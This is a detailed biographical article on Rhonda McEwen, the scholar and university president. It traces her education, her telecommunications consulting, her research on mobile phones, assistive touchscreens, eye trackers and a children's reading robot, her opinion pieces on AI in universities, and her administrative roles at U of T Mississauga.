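# Rhonda McEwen: from telecommunications and information research to university president

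## Education, work in industry and the doctorate, 1994 to 2009

Rhonda McEwen is a Trinidad-born scholar of how people communicate through and with machines. Since 14 October 2026 she has been president and vice-chancellor (the chief executive) of the University of Victoria, a public university with more than 22,000 students in Victoria, British Columbia. From July 2022 to July 2026 she held the same title at Victoria University, Toronto, a different and much smaller institution. Victoria University comprises Victoria College and Emmanuel College. It is a federated part of the University of Toronto, with its own president and governing board.

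McEwen took her doctorate at the University of Toronto's Faculty of Information, also known as the iSchool, a graduate school on the university's main campus, St. George, in the centre of the city. From 2011 her post was at the Institute of Communication, Culture, Information and Technology (ICCIT), part of U of T Mississauga (UTM), a second campus to the west. She also held a graduate appointment at the Faculty, so she taught undergraduates in Mississauga and master's and doctoral students downtown.

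### Four degrees

McEwen's first degree was a BSc with a double major in sociology and management from the St. Augustine campus of the University of the West Indies, in Trinidad. According to her 2026 CV, she received first-class honours and was valedictorian in July 1994.

McEwen went to London in 1996 on a Chevening Scholarship, the British government's award for graduate study in the United Kingdom. In August 1997 she completed an MBA in information technology management, with honours and a prize for her final project, at the business school of City University, London (now City St George's, University of London).

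McEwen's third degree, an MSc in telecommunications from the engineering college of the University of Colorado, Boulder, was more technical. She finished it summa cum laude in December 2000. Her dissertation, "Openness Under Siege", was about using open source (software whose code anyone may read, change and pass on) to help universities and companies do research together.

McEwen then earned a PhD in information at the University of Toronto. She dates it to October 2009, and the Faculty of Information's directory of completed theses also lists her dissertation under 2009. By then she had studied management twice and engineering once, but her doctorate was about how young people make and keep friends, a subject closer to the sociology she had started with.

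### Telecommunications and consulting

McEwen worked for the national telephone company, Telecommunications Services of Trinidad and Tobago (TSTT), before she became a consultant, according to *The Power of Touch*, a U of T Magazine profile from her time as director of ICCIT. Her 2026 CV combines that job with one at Cable & Wireless, a British telecommunications group that part-owned TSTT, in a single entry dated 1994 to 1999. The entry lists her as a manager in consulting for information technology compliance, work that generally involves checking that a company's systems and procedures meet the rules that apply to them.

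McEwen then worked in consulting at Deloitte, in Canada and the UK, from 2000 to 2003. She lists two positions there, summer associate and manager, the second on information technology management. In 2003 she moved to Toronto, and until 2005 she was a senior management consultant in Global Business Services, IBM's consulting arm.

Her clients were largely in the industry she had come from. University of Toronto Mississauga's staff page, *Rhonda N. McEwen*, describes her as working for companies that provide digital communication media services and then as a management consultant to those same companies. During her Deloitte years, she wrote "Computers Have a Hard Time Speaking Our Language", a 2001 article on voice-enabled services for the *Financial Times*, and a 2002 special report on "next generation fraud" for *Communications Week International*. The 2001 article, the earliest item on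 her publication list, treats people's attempts to talk to machines as a commercial problem, and her research on that subject began much later.

Short biographies often credit McEwen with more than 15 years in the private sector, but her own CVs show fewer. In the 2026 version, her jobs in industry run from 1994 to 2005, a span of about eleven years that includes both her master's degrees. An older CV, which lists her work up to 2023, places her at Cable & Wireless only in the UK, from 1997 to 1999, and includes no job in Trinidad. On that version, her industry career lasted about eight years.

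The two CVs are easier to reconcile than they look. U of T Magazine confirms the Trinidad job, and the scholarship dates leave room for it between the first degree and the MBA. The older CV would then simply omit TSTT, while the newer one runs two periods of work together across the year in London. The likeliest order of events is this:

| Years | Work | Study |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–1996 (end date inferred) | TSTT, Trinidad | – |
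| 1996–1997 | – | MBA, London |
| 1997–1999 | Cable & Wireless, UK | – |
| To December 2000 | Deloitte, as summer associate (date inferred) | MSc, Boulder |
| 2000–2003 | Deloitte, Canada and UK | – |
| 2003–2005 | IBM, Canada | – |
| 2006–2009 | Teaching at the Faculty of Information | PhD, Toronto |

The summer job's place in this order is a guess based on its title, since firms usually give such posts to students. If the order is right, McEwen had around nine years of full-time work in industry. The total could reach eleven if an employer kept her on the payroll while she studied, but the dates rule out fifteen.

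The number may have come from the UTM page, according to which McEwen "has worked with and researched in" digital communication media for 15 years. The same sentence also appears on her staff page at the University of Toronto Faculty of Information, *Rhonda McEwen*. The total includes research, but the rest of the sentence mentions only companies and consulting, so a hurried reader could easily take all 15 years as business experience. The surrounding paragraph must date from 2015 or later, because it mentions a journal that first published her work that year. Counting back 15 years from 2015 gives 2000, the year she joined Deloitte, so she would have spent only about a third of the period in industry and the rest at the university. Someone may also have kept the number from an earlier draft and updated only the text around it.

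McEwen left consulting because she was growing restless and could not dig deep into the problems that interested her, according to a paraphrase in U of T Magazine. This explanation fits the job, since a consultant's clients choose the problem and decide when the work is finished, whereas doctoral students largely make those decisions themselves.

### "A World More Intimate"

The Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, a federal funding body, supported McEwen's doctorate with a scholarship of $105,000 over the three years to 2009. She was teaching at the Faculty of Information by 2006. In the winter terms of 2007, 2008 and 2009 she taught a graduate course called Telecommunications in Information Systems, which had between 33 and 37 students each time. She also ran workshops on Microsoft's project-planning and diagramming software.

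McEwen studied mobile phones from early on, and not only students' use of them. Her *Selected Books, Journal Articles and Book Chapters* includes an October 2007 conference paper on drugs, law and mobile phones, which she later turned into a journal article. In May 2008 she presented a paper in Manila on how young people use phones "in times of transition", which became the theme of her thesis.

McEwen's dissertation is about the part that mobile phones play in "maintaining and extending social networks", a phrase from its subtitle. A social network here is a person's circle of friends, family and acquaintances, not an online service. Maintaining a network means keeping existing ties, and extending it means making new ones. A phone might help with both, or help with one while hindering the other. The first year of university is a good time to study this, because students leave a settled circle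 of friends and have to build another within a few months. McEwen studied first-year students at the University of Toronto and at Ryerson University, now Toronto Metropolitan University.

The most detailed public figures come from a talk McEwen gave in June 2011, which Mary-Beth (2011) summarised in *IST Spring Conference*, a Toronto Public Library blog post. The post does not identify the study as the dissertation, but the universities, year of study and subject all match, so it is very probably the same work. The sample was 175 students aged 17 to 22, of whom 58% were women, 60% were born in Canada and 43% (about 75) had just left home for the first time.

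About 85% of the students called friends and family every day. Many admitted to faking phone calls, for instance when walking home alone at night or to avoid starting a conversation with the stranger in the next seat. Some slept with the phone under the pillow. At first, more than 40% were uncomfortable calling a new acquaintance's mobile number, and they were even less willing to call a number that a third person had passed on.

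That last result helps explain the others. If students felt that a mobile number was private, they had to feel fairly close to someone before calling. They could easily call an old friend but first had to get to know a classmate, so the phone was much better for reaching people they already knew.

There is little evidence of McEwen's method. Percentages from 175 people suggest a questionnaire, and the stories about faked calls suggest that she also let students describe their habits in their own words. Mary-Beth reports that the students had adjusted by the second term, which implies that McEwen either returned to them during the year or asked them to look back. In March 2009, a few months before finishing, she gave a talk in Toronto called "Social Network Analysis Methodology in Youth". In social network analysis, a researcher typically asks each person to name the people who matter to them,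 records how close they are and how they keep in touch, and then compares the maps of these ties between groups or over time. This would suit a thesis about maintaining and extending networks well, but the talk's title does not prove that McEwen used it.

McEwen was surprised by the result for commuter students, who live at home and travel in for classes. According to U of T Magazine, using a cellphone made these students less likely to develop a support network at university. For a student who feels lonely in a lecture hall full of strangers, the easiest remedy without a phone is to speak to the person in the next seat. With a phone, it is quicker and safer to text a friend from school. The text relieves the loneliness, so the student has less reason to speak to a stranger, and over a term this habit maintains old friendships at the expense of new ones. McEwen described students as "using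 the device as a gatekeeper of your social life".

In Mary-Beth's more cheerful account of the talk, phones calmed the students' anxieties and so helped them settle in. Both accounts can be true, because a phone could ease students' anxiety while making it harder for them to find friends on campus. This perhaps mattered little for students who had moved into residence, since they would get to know neighbours and share meals anyway. Commuters who spent the gaps between classes texting had fewer other chances to meet people.

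The pattern among commuters is plausible, but the causal claim is harder to establish. Commuters spend less time on campus, and their old friends often live nearby, so one would expect them to make fewer university friends even without phones. Heavy texting to old friends might be as much a result of having fewer university friends as a cause. Comparing commuters who used their phones a great deal with those who used them little would help test the claim, but neither public account gives such a comparison or the number of commuters in the sample. The iPhone went on sale in Canada only in July 2008, so most of these students would have had phones for calling and texting. The results may not carry over to later students who meet their classmates in group chats before term starts.

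McEwen planned to return to the same students in their final year, which would have shown whether the commuters caught up. No title on her publication list looks like that follow-up. She did extend the work to students who had recently arrived in Canada. In June 2010, she and Nadia Caidi, also of the University of Toronto, presented a paper on the role of new media in the relationships of domestic and newly arrived first-year students in Toronto. It was published in *Texting Home* as McEwan and Caidi (2013), with McEwen's name misspelled. Newcomers are an interesting case for the thesis's argument because their old friends may be an ocean away. They can still take comfort in a text message, but they can't meet those friends at the weekend, so they have a stronger reason than the commuters to look for company on campus.

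While finishing her PhD, McEwen also began to wonder what such devices could do for people who do not speak, which led to her later research on technology and disability.

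## Professor and Canada Research Chair: research and public positions on AI

McEwen's first faculty job was a limited-term assistant professorship at the Faculty of Information from 2010 to 2011, according to her CV. She moved to ICCIT as an assistant professor in 2011, and became an associate professor in 2016 and a full professor in 2021.

According to The Medium, U of T Mississauga's student newspaper, McEwen was the first tenured professor ICCIT hired. Assistant professors don't usually have tenure, so this probably means hers was the first tenure-track post there. Early on, she taught an introductory course on communication technologies that had 475 students in the fall of 2011 and 500 a year later.

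### Touchscreens in special-needs classrooms

McEwen became interested in people who do not speak after a kindergarten teacher of special-needs children mentioned how much they loved the iPod Touch, an Apple device similar to an iPhone but without the phone function.

In one early study, McEwen followed 25 special-needs students in grades 7 to 12 for five months as they used touchscreens, according to a U of T Magazine profile. She trained teachers to collect the data because the students were unlikely to respond well to researchers in the classroom. McEwen and her collaborators found that the devices improved students' attention, motivation and confidence and encouraged them to help each other learn, although the software had limitations. "Especially Social", a 2012 paper by McEwen, Campigotto and Demmans Epp on an app in special-needs classrooms, probably reports this study.

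The teachers who acted as observers knew what the study was for, and any who hoped the device would help may have noticed the good days more. Some of the students' enthusiasm may also have been due to novelty. Without a similar class doing the same lessons on paper, it is hard to tell how much the touchscreen itself contributed.

McEwen's separate study of children with autism has firmer numbers. She began it in 2010 with 12 mostly nonverbal pupils at Beverley Public School, a Toronto primary school for children with disabilities, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Hand-held computers aid communication, social skills for children with autism, research shows*. From January to June, the children used the iPod Touch and the iPad to identify themselves to others and to do reading and number exercises. Medical Xpress (2013) reported that all of them made at least mild gains in communication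 and that nine made statistically significant gains. McEwen later expanded the study to 36 pupils, with similar early results. The iPad reached Canadian shops only at the end of May 2010, so the first group must have mostly used the iPod Touch.

The devices cost roughly $200 to $600 each, according to HealthDay, while purpose-built speech aids can cost thousands. The lower price made the result useful to schools even if the effect was modest. It may well have been, since six months of ordinary teaching would also have raised some of the scores.

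McEwen was more sceptical about tablets for children in general. With Adam Dubé, a postdoctoral researcher in her group who later moved to McGill University, she launched a study of 120 pupils, from junior kindergarten to Grade 2, using maths apps on four kinds of tablet. In their 2017 book, *Understanding Tablets from Early Childhood to Adulthood*, she and Dubé dispute the popular idea that children use tablets intuitively. The alternative, named in the title of their 2016 paper "Intuitive or Idiomatic?", is that tablet gestures are like idioms. Nobody can guess what an idiom such as "kick the bucket" means, but it is easy to use once learned, and the same is true of pinching a screen to shrink a picture. Working out the gestures adds to a child's cognitive load, leaving less working memory for the sum. McEwen and Dubé also found that tablets could be very distracting for students with attention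 deficit disorder.

### What McEwen contributed to Julia

The autism research led to a role at Sesame Workshop, the producer of *Sesame Street*. The show's autistic character, Julia, first appeared in a 2015 storybook and joined the television programme in April 2017. Accounts differ on how much McEwen's research contributed to the character. University of Toronto Mississauga's *UTM professor awarded Canada Research Chair* says it "informed the creation of Julia", while Howell's *‘Cyborg Self-Portrait’ of Rhonda McEwen Merges Science and the Arts* makes the stronger claim that it "led to the creation of Julia".

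McEwen gave a more modest account of her role to University of Toronto Mississauga. She said the Workshop approached her because of her research on apps for autistic children, and that she then worked with other researchers to provide evidence and comment on the design of Julia's stories and the accompanying apps.

McEwen spoke at an exploratory Sesame Street meeting on autism in May 2012, and she was one of the advisory board members who wrote a 2014 report on how autism affects families. The university dates her advisory work to 2013, but her CV lists a seat on the autism advisory board only from February 2017, perhaps because an informal group became a standing board. Sesame Workshop created Julia, but McEwen was advising early enough to influence the character, as one expert among several.

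### The Canada Research Chair

McEwen's Tier 2 Canada Research Chair in Tactile Interfaces, Communication and Cognition began in 2016, and she renewed it in 2021. The federal government gives universities Tier 2 chairs for researchers it sees as emerging leaders. Each chair brings $100,000 a year for a five-year term and can be renewed once. McEwen puts the total value of hers at $1,000,000.

University of Toronto Mississauga lists three projects under the chair. The first was about eye gaze and touch as ways of communicating, especially for people with Rett syndrome, a rare genetic disorder that impedes speech and mainly affects girls. The second was about wearable devices that combine sight and touch, and the third, on virtual reality, was about how proprioception, the sense of where one's body is, contributes to thinking.

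The eye-gaze project led to a substantial paper in 2020. For the virtual reality project, McEwen, Michelle Lui and a colleague built a simulation that takes biology students inside an *E. coli* bacterium to learn how it regulates its genes. The wearables project is the hardest to find on McEwen's publication list. The chair also let her pay undergraduate assistants, some of whom had been volunteering.

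McEwen's Canada Research Chair has almost certainly ended. She gives its dates as 2016 to 2026, she has used her one renewal, and she could not simply take the chair to Victoria because it belongs to the University of Toronto. However, Ron Fanfair's *Rhonda McEwen brings global perspective and student-centred vision to University of Victoria* (2026), published in June, still describes her as the chairholder, and there seems to be no official notice that the chair has ended.

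### Eye-gaze devices: tool or partner?

A touchscreen is of little use to children who cannot control their hands. An eye tracker may suit them better, because it uses a camera to detect where they are looking on a screen. If a child keeps looking at a picture of a dog, the device plays the word "dog".

In *Interlocutors and Interactions* (2020), McEwen, Atcha and colleagues studied 12 nonverbal children aged 4 to 12, four of them with Rett syndrome, at a special-needs school in downtown Toronto. For three months, teachers filmed the children twice a week as they used eye trackers. The researchers assessed the children before and after with the Communication Matrix, a test of early communication skills. Of the 11 children who completed both assessments, eight improved, one stayed the same and two scored slightly lower. The average score rose from 41 to about 53, a statistically significant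 change.

The researchers also found that sessions lasted longer when the adult sitting with the child spoke in a lively voice, averaging 149 seconds, compared with 93 when the voice was neutral. Sessions averaged 134 seconds with a teacher the child knew and 112 with one the child did not, a difference that could be due to chance. McEwen and her colleagues had expected a larger difference. If the result holds, a child who depends on such a device could use it with a wider range of people.

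The results warrant caution because the study had no comparison group and 11 of the children had used some form of eye-gaze communication before. Session length is a doubtful measure of success, since a lively adult may keep a game going longer. The session counts are also inconsistent, because the researchers report 164 sessions but their average of 9.25 per child gives only 111. Teachers noticed improvements six months later, but nobody measured them.

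In their larger argument about the device, McEwen and her colleagues draw the classroom as a triangle of student, teacher and technology, label the technology "tool or partner", and conclude that it was both. They start from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's view that communication succeeds only if understanding runs in both directions. The child has to learn that a steady gaze produces a word, and the device has to register that gaze correctly. On this view, the child communicates with the device as well as through it. The device also responded the same way whichever adult was present, which may have made an unfamiliar adult less of a handicap.

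One can accept all the results and still reject the conclusion that the eye tracker is a partner. It measures where the eyes point and plays a recording, so it does not understand the child in any ordinary sense. A light switch also responds reliably to the right action, but few people would call it a partner. The researchers already regarded the eye tracker as a partner when they designed the study, so their results can illustrate that view but hardly confirm it. They also point out that the unfamiliar adults were trained staff from the same school, which alone may explain the familiarity result.

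The idea is more convincing as a guide to what to study. When an adult interprets a nonverbal child's glances, it can be hard to know whether the message is the child's or the adult's. An eye tracker removes some of that doubt. To see how well it does so, researchers have to examine the child's exchanges with the machine as well as with the teacher.

### Human-machine communication and the Sage handbook

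Researchers in human-machine communication study exchanges of this kind, in which a device or program is a partner and not only a channel between people. For example, a voice assistant is a partner when someone asks it for the weather, because there is no person at the other end. McEwen's dissertation was about phones as channels to friends, whereas the eye-gaze device was both a channel to the teacher and a partner.

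McEwen joined the editorial board of the journal *Human-Machine Communication* in 2019 and taught an undergraduate course on the subject in 2020. She edited the 640-page *Sage Handbook of Human–Machine Communication* (2023) with Andrea Guzman and Steve Jones. She and Jones wrote its chapter on how the field relates to computer-supported cooperative work, the older study of how people use computers to work together.

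McEwen told Howell that while preparing the handbook she was thinking about Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist who described media as extensions of human abilities. His idea fits awkwardly with her idea of a device as a partner, because an extension such as a pair of glasses becomes almost part of the wearer, while a partner is somebody else. A device that speaks for a child can perhaps be both, since it serves as the child's voice to the teacher but the child also has to learn how it works.

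### The robot that stayed

A robot with a voice and expressive eyes is much easier to see as a partner. Luka, a commercial robot about 24 centimetres tall, recognises picture books through a camera and reads them aloud. In 2021 McEwen and Zhao Zhao, then a postdoctoral researcher in her group, studied 20 Toronto-area families who had recently bought one for a child aged three to six. They followed the families for about six months through usage logs, questionnaires and interviews, and found that the children engaged strongly with the robot.

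Zhao and McEwen (2025), in *The robot that stayed*, returned to 19 of the families four years later, when the children were seven to ten and too old for the robot's reading lessons. Eighteen families still had Luka, and the other had given it to a younger cousin. The families used it far less after the first year, but 12 spoke of it with affection or as a kind of person, and 14 had made it part of household routines, such as bedtime stories or play with younger siblings. One nine-year-old called it "kind of like my little brother". Another cried when the battery ran out, thinking the family had killed it. An eight-year-old had swapped roles with the robot and was teaching it new stories.

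Eighteen of the 19 families kept the robot, but families keep many things that their children have outgrown, and the study did not compare the robot with stuffed animals or old tablets in the same homes. These families had also paid for the robot and agreed to take part in research on it. Zhao and McEwen warn that parents' memories may be selective or idealised.

The interviews are good evidence that children can treat a robot as a companion for years. They are weaker evidence that the robot's ability to communicate caused this attachment, because the children remained fond of it after most of the interaction had stopped. Children may also worry about the feelings of a teddy bear, which can't communicate.

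### Public positions on AI

McEwen was already president of Victoria University, Toronto, when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some universities soon banned it for essays. In *Academic papers written by AI get a solid B*, published in the *Toronto Star* on 22 January 2023, McEwen (2023) argued that universities should change their teaching instead. She compared the alarm to mathematicians' reaction to the calculator, and pointed out that programming students already learn to reuse other people's code. She proposed treating the chatbot as a "first draft engine". Students would take an AI draft worth a B, find its weaknesses and improve it to an A-plus. They would still cite their sources, and learn to ask where the data came from and who was missing from it.

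This exercise works only while the AI draft is clearly worse than what a good student can write. As the drafts improve, the student has less to add, and the teacher finds it harder to tell who added it. Maimann (2025) reported for CBC News, in *Canadian universities grapple with evaluating students amid AI cheating fears*, that by June 2025 some Canadian professors had turned to written or oral exams. McEwen's advice on checking sources has held up better, since even a polished draft can contain errors.

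On 27 September 2023, the Ottawa political newspaper *The Hill Times* published McEwen's *AI is not intelligent and needs regulation now* (2023). She argued that "intelligence" is the wrong word for software that uses millions of examples to predict what best follows a pattern. Human intelligence is also built on data, she wrote, but people understand context, subtext and perspective. Because AI lacks these, she argued, it has no moral framework, which makes it an efficient tool for people who want to do harm.

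This account of what AI can do has aged badly. AI systems have since proved mathematical conjectures that specialists had failed to prove for decades, in some cases with proofs that a computer can check step by step. A proof of an open problem cannot be a copy of an earlier one, and it must be correct, not merely plausible. One can still call this pattern recognition, but the term then covers much of what people usually mean by intelligence. McEwen did write that AI was "at the moment" more about pattern recognition, but her headline and opening sentence have no such qualification.

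Her point about context was stronger in 2023, but she later treated it as something to test in her research. In 2024 she and three colleagues published a paper assessing GPT-4's "communicative competence" in Trinidadian English. Linguists use that term for knowing what is appropriate to say in a given setting, as well as what is grammatical. The moral question is harder to settle, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests, with imperfect results, but a model can follow a rule without understanding the reason for it.

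McEwen's second claim, that Canada should regulate AI by law, does not depend on the first. She gave the example of a fake video of Volodymyr Zelensky surrendering, which can mislead people whether or not the software behind it is intelligent. Governments had regulated radio and television but largely left the early internet alone, and she thought it was time to revisit that choice. She answered the objection that rules would limit creativity or free speech by saying that Canada's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator already protects the public from harm. More capable AI strengthens her case and adds the danger that systems could cause harm while acting on their own. She did not discuss that danger because she was writing about people misusing a tool.

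She did not propose specific rules or mention the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, the federal bill then before Parliament. In an April 2023 debate recorded on openparliament.ca, one speaker had already said that the bill predated recent advances and would not meet the need. The bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The federal government has since produced a new AI strategy, but a speaker in the Senate still called for legislation that could keep up with the technology. Law professor Emily Laidlaw also told a Senate committee that Canada needs to update its laws.

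By 2025 McEwen's emphasis had moved from restraining AI to using it. In *Elbows up and all hands in*, published in University Affairs on 8 May 2025, she argued that Canadian businesses are slow to adopt AI because they lack skilled workers, not because they are unaware of it. She wanted digital literacy at every level of education, more partnerships between universities and industry, and tax incentives and matching grants for joint research. She also wanted technical training to include the humanities, so that graduates could understand AI's effects on society as well as write code. Her main evidence was a report on the demand for AI skills. Firms might also hold back because of cost or doubtful returns, which more university courses would do little to address.

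She did not mention regulation in that article, but in 2024 she became a co-investigator on a $241,091 project about AI-generated sexual exploitation of children.

In June 2026 McEwen told Ron Fanfair that AI was "probably one of the biggest forces for universities right now". She said that professors have to accept that students use it and will keep using it, much as she had argued in 2023. She also thought it could be used in university administration, with safeguards for privacy, security and ethics. It was already shortening research timelines, she said, by helping to collect, clean and analyse data. In 2023 she had mostly discussed students' use of AI and how universities must respond, but she now expected it to change how universities themselves work.

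## Director, adviser and dean at U of T Mississauga, 2014 to 2022

McEwen's first university management role was associate director of ICCIT, a post she held from July 2014 to December 2018. According to McEwen's CV, she was the institute's liaison with Sheridan College, a nearby public college whose instructors taught practical media courses in two of ICCIT's degree programmes. She chaired ICCIT's research salon, helped choose new professors and sat on the campus's research council. As a council member, she helped develop a policy to support female researchers on parental leave, according to the University of Toronto's *Rhonda McEwen appointed dean of U of T Mississauga*.

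She was acting director three times: for three months in spring 2015, for the second half of 2017 and for the last three months of 2018. She served a year in total before she got the job permanently. According to her CV, she was on research sabbatical from January to December 2018, so she either came back early or did both at once.

Two outside professors, Sarah Banet-Weiser of the University of Southern California and Geoffrey Rockwell of the University of Alberta, reviewed ICCIT in April 2017. The University of Toronto (2018) published their main findings with a reply from the campus dean's office. The reviewers praised the institute's research and morale, but wanted it to connect its theory courses better with Sheridan's technical ones, rethink the degrees it shared with the Faculty of Information, and provide more staff for advising and internships. The dean's office planned to close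 four failing programmes, write a new agreement with Sheridan, and hire four professors. Much of McEwen's agenda as director was therefore set before she started.

### Director of ICCIT

McEwen became ICCIT's second director on 1 January 2019, succeeding Anthony Wensley, for a term due to end on 31 December 2023. As director, she reported to UTM's dean. She kept her Canada Research Chair and continued to teach, including a course on IT consulting, her former profession.

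She told The Medium that ICCIT was no longer "new and growing" and that it was time to make strategic decisions. She planned a mentorship programme and a certificate through which students could get paid work experience. She also wanted to "cluster" some of ICCIT's work with other units' work because its subjects overlapped with psychology and computer science.

The certificate has the clearest result, although the university had already approved it when she gave the interview. It is almost certainly the "professional experience certificate" that the university later credited to her directorship, and she may have done much of the work as associate director. The mentorship programme is harder to trace and does not appear in either of the university's two announcements of her next post, though both list her achievements at ICCIT.

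ICCIT formed some ties with other departments. By 2022, two of its assistant professors held joint posts with the Department of Management, and it was developing a minor in game studies with the English department. Such ties were not entirely McEwen's idea, because the dean had approved a joint post with Management before she became director.

Three combined degrees were also due to close in her first year as director. They let students take an ICCIT bachelor's degree and a master's at the Faculty of Information in five and a half years instead of six. According to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Program Closure* (2019), they had never attracted more than three applications in a year since 2014, and only one student had finished. McEwen approved the closure on ICCIT's behalf in September 2019, effective 1 January 2020. A fourth programme, in interactive digital media, closed that June,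 according to a University of Toronto list (2020).

To justify closing the combined degrees, UTM cited the 2017 reviewers, who had recommended that it drop or redesign them. Closing them was easy to defend anyway, because only one student had graduated in five years. Many ICCIT students still went on to the master's by applying separately.

### The break with Sheridan

The largest change of McEwen's directorship was the decision to end joint teaching with Sheridan. Since the early 2000s, students in ICCIT's main programme had taken courses at UTM and learned skills such as video production and web design at Sheridan, where they could also earn a college certificate. In 2018 the dean's office still planned to improve this arrangement through a new agreement and a joint committee.

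McEwen had been the liaison with Sheridan for more than four years. As director she consulted ICCIT's staff between January and June 2019 and the dean's office that September, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Major Modification* (2022). In March 2020 UTM and Sheridan held town halls to tell students that the two institutions would separate. They admitted the last joint class in fall 2021, and UTM planned to take over the teaching in stages from 2022 to 2024. ICCIT chose to move 20 of the 34 courses taught at Sheridan and drop the other 14, including courses on animation, comics and advanced audio production.

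The change made practical sense because students had to commute between two campuses, follow two sets of rules and use two online course systems. Some courses overlapped, particularly in game design. Enrolment in the main programme had also grown by 154% between 2014 and 2020, making the timetable harder to manage.

UTM also claimed support from the 2017 review, but this part of its case is weaker because the published summary of the review contains no recommendation to end the partnership with Sheridan. The reviewers had praised the collaboration and asked for closer integration. UTM argued, reasonably, that theory and practice would be easiest to integrate if one institution taught both. The change also meant that students lost the Sheridan certificate, which ICCIT replaced with a certificate of completion for attending ten media workshops.

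### What "stand-alone" means

In 2021 the university announced that ICCIT had "evolved into a stand-alone unit" under McEwen's direction. This probably refers to the break with Sheridan, because the institute's formal status did not change while she was director. The University of Toronto's *Institute of Communication, Culture and Information Technology Name Change* (2013) confirms that ICCIT had been an "extra-departmental unit" of the highest category (EDU:A) since 1 July 2010. McEwen joined a year after that date.

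In *Extra-Departmental Units (EDUs)*, Ciantar and Petersen (2019) explain what this status allows. An EDU:A can hold a professor's primary appointment, which is at least 51% of the post. A category B unit can hold no more than 49%, so its professors need a primary appointment elsewhere. Units in both categories can offer their own undergraduate programmes without going through a department, while those in categories C and D have much less freedom. In practice an EDU:A works much like a department, with a director who runs it and a dean who is responsible for its finances and administration.

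The power to hire made a great difference to ICCIT. Its main programme previously had no permanent professors, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Omnibus Proposal to Disestablish the Institute of Communication and Culture* (2010), and relied on one associate professor on loan from Management, one part-time contract employee, and teachers from other departments or on short contracts. By 2022 ICCIT had hired 24 professors of its own, enough for UTM to argue that it could do without Sheridan. McEwen contributed to this growth as an early hire and as a member of search committees from 2012 to 2017, though the institute was already independent when she arrived.

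Alexandra Gillespie, the campus's principal, and Cheryl Regehr, the university's provost, were more careful in *Appointment of Professor Rhonda McEwen as Vice-Principal, Academic & Dean* (2021), crediting her with "a key role" in ICCIT's development as a stand-alone unit "over the years".

They also wrote that ICCIT's enrolment had grown by more than 20% in the past five years, student retention had improved to over 90%, and successful "student grant applications" had risen by 70%. The university's news story gave the period as "her five-year term" and described the grants as the faculty's, not the students'. Ron Fanfair's *Rhonda McEwen is the U of T's Mississauga campus new Dean* (2021) repeats the news story's version.

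McEwen had been director for only 26 months by then, so more than half of the five years fell before her directorship. She was associate director for most of the earlier period and deserves some of the credit, but so does Wensley. The grants more likely went to faculty, who make most applications for research money. The percentage means little without the number of grants, because a rise from ten to 17 would be enough to produce it.

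McEwen left the directorship in June 2021, halfway through her term, to become dean.

### Special adviser on anti-racism and equity

From September 2020 to June 2021, while running ICCIT, McEwen was Gillespie's special adviser on anti-racism and equity. She was the first person to hold the post. *Office of the Vice-President & Principal* (University of Toronto Mississauga, 2024) lists the post's creation among UTM's measures against anti-Black racism.

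McEwen's post began in the same month as a university-wide Anti-Black Racism Task Force, set up after the protests over the killing of George Floyd. The task force had 25 members, and the university accepted all 56 of its recommendations, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T accepts all 56 recommendations of Anti-Black Racism Task Force*. The task force was separate from McEwen's job, so its results should not count as hers.

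McEwen's work as adviser is much harder to document. The university's announcements connect her with Black Table Talks, a networking programme for Black students and staff at UTM, but do not say that she started it or did this work as adviser. UTM later opened an Office of Black Initiatives with two full-time staff, without crediting her. An adviser's work is often private, so she may have influenced such decisions, but there seems to be no public report or policy from her ten months in the post.

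### The Black Research Network

McEwen's part in founding the Black Research Network is better documented. The network supports Black scholars across the University of Toronto's three campuses with grants, mentoring and events. McEwen, Beth Coleman and three other professors spent about a year developing it before its launch in October 2021, according to Research Money's *University of Toronto's Black Research Network launches with ambitious agenda*, and the university gave it $1 million in base funding. Some of that work must have overlapped with her time as adviser, but the network was a joint project for the whole university.

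McEwen explained why the Black Research Network was needed in the University of Toronto's *Black Research Network sparks collaboration, boosts Black excellence at U of T* (2024). A scholar who is the only Black researcher in a field may not want to ask colleagues how to get published or write a grant proposal, for fear of seeming not to know the job. Some also feel that they represent all Black academics, which makes any mistake seem more serious. The network gives these scholars other people to ask for advice.

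Coleman was the first director of the Black Research Network. McEwen took over as interim director in the summer of 2023, a year after leaving UTM. The Black Research Network (2023) announced that she would serve until December, but she stayed until the end of June 2024, when Enid Montague succeeded her. The Black Research Network (2024) reports that during that year it started a fellowship programme for faculty, a $70,000 postdoctoral fellowship and a $10,000 artist's residency. It had 228 members by the time she left.

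McEwen said on a fundraising page that more Black scholars were applying for large grants, but she gave no figures. She also wanted a more formal mentoring system and a way to bring in undergraduates. The network appointed its first associate director of mentorship in September 2026, more than two years after her interim term ended.

### One year as dean

Gillespie and Regehr announced McEwen's appointment as UTM's vice-principal, academic and dean on 4 March 2021, after a committee of the university's Academic Board approved it. She succeeded Amrita Daniere, with a five-year term starting on 1 July.

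The dean is the campus's senior academic officer. The job covers degree programmes, the hiring and promotion of professors, support for teaching, and academic integrity, according to *Nicholas Rule*, University of Toronto Mississauga's staff page for a later dean. The campus's organisation chart places the registrar and the heads of all academic units under the dean.

When ICCIT was short of teachers in 2017 and 2018, it needed the dean's permission to look for four new professors, and the dean also provided for three temporary ones. McEwen needed the dean's office to approve her programme closures when she was director. After she became dean, she could grant or refuse such requests from every department on the campus, although a committee still had to vote on major changes to programmes.

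McEwen took her stated aims from Gillespie's priorities for the campus: research by students and faculty, inclusive communities and sustainable spaces, and academic innovation and student success. These are too broad to test after one year. In May 2021, during the pandemic, she gave Ron Fanfair more specific aims. She wanted to bring students and researchers back to campus and look at which courses might usefully stay online.

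The clearest record of her year as dean is the formal proposal she sponsored in May 2022 to end ICCIT's joint teaching with Sheridan, a change she had prepared as the institute's director. A vice-dean also examined the proposal and signed off on it, and the campus's Academic Affairs Committee had the final decision. During the same academic year, ICCIT searched for three new professors, two in design and one in visual studies, to help teach the courses coming from Sheridan.

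McEwen also represented the faculty at equity events and remained on the steering committee she had joined in 2020 for a planned arts, culture and technology building. This record gives little basis for judging her as dean, because a new programme or professor can take more than a year to arrange. The three recruits were due to start on 1 July 2022, the day after she left.

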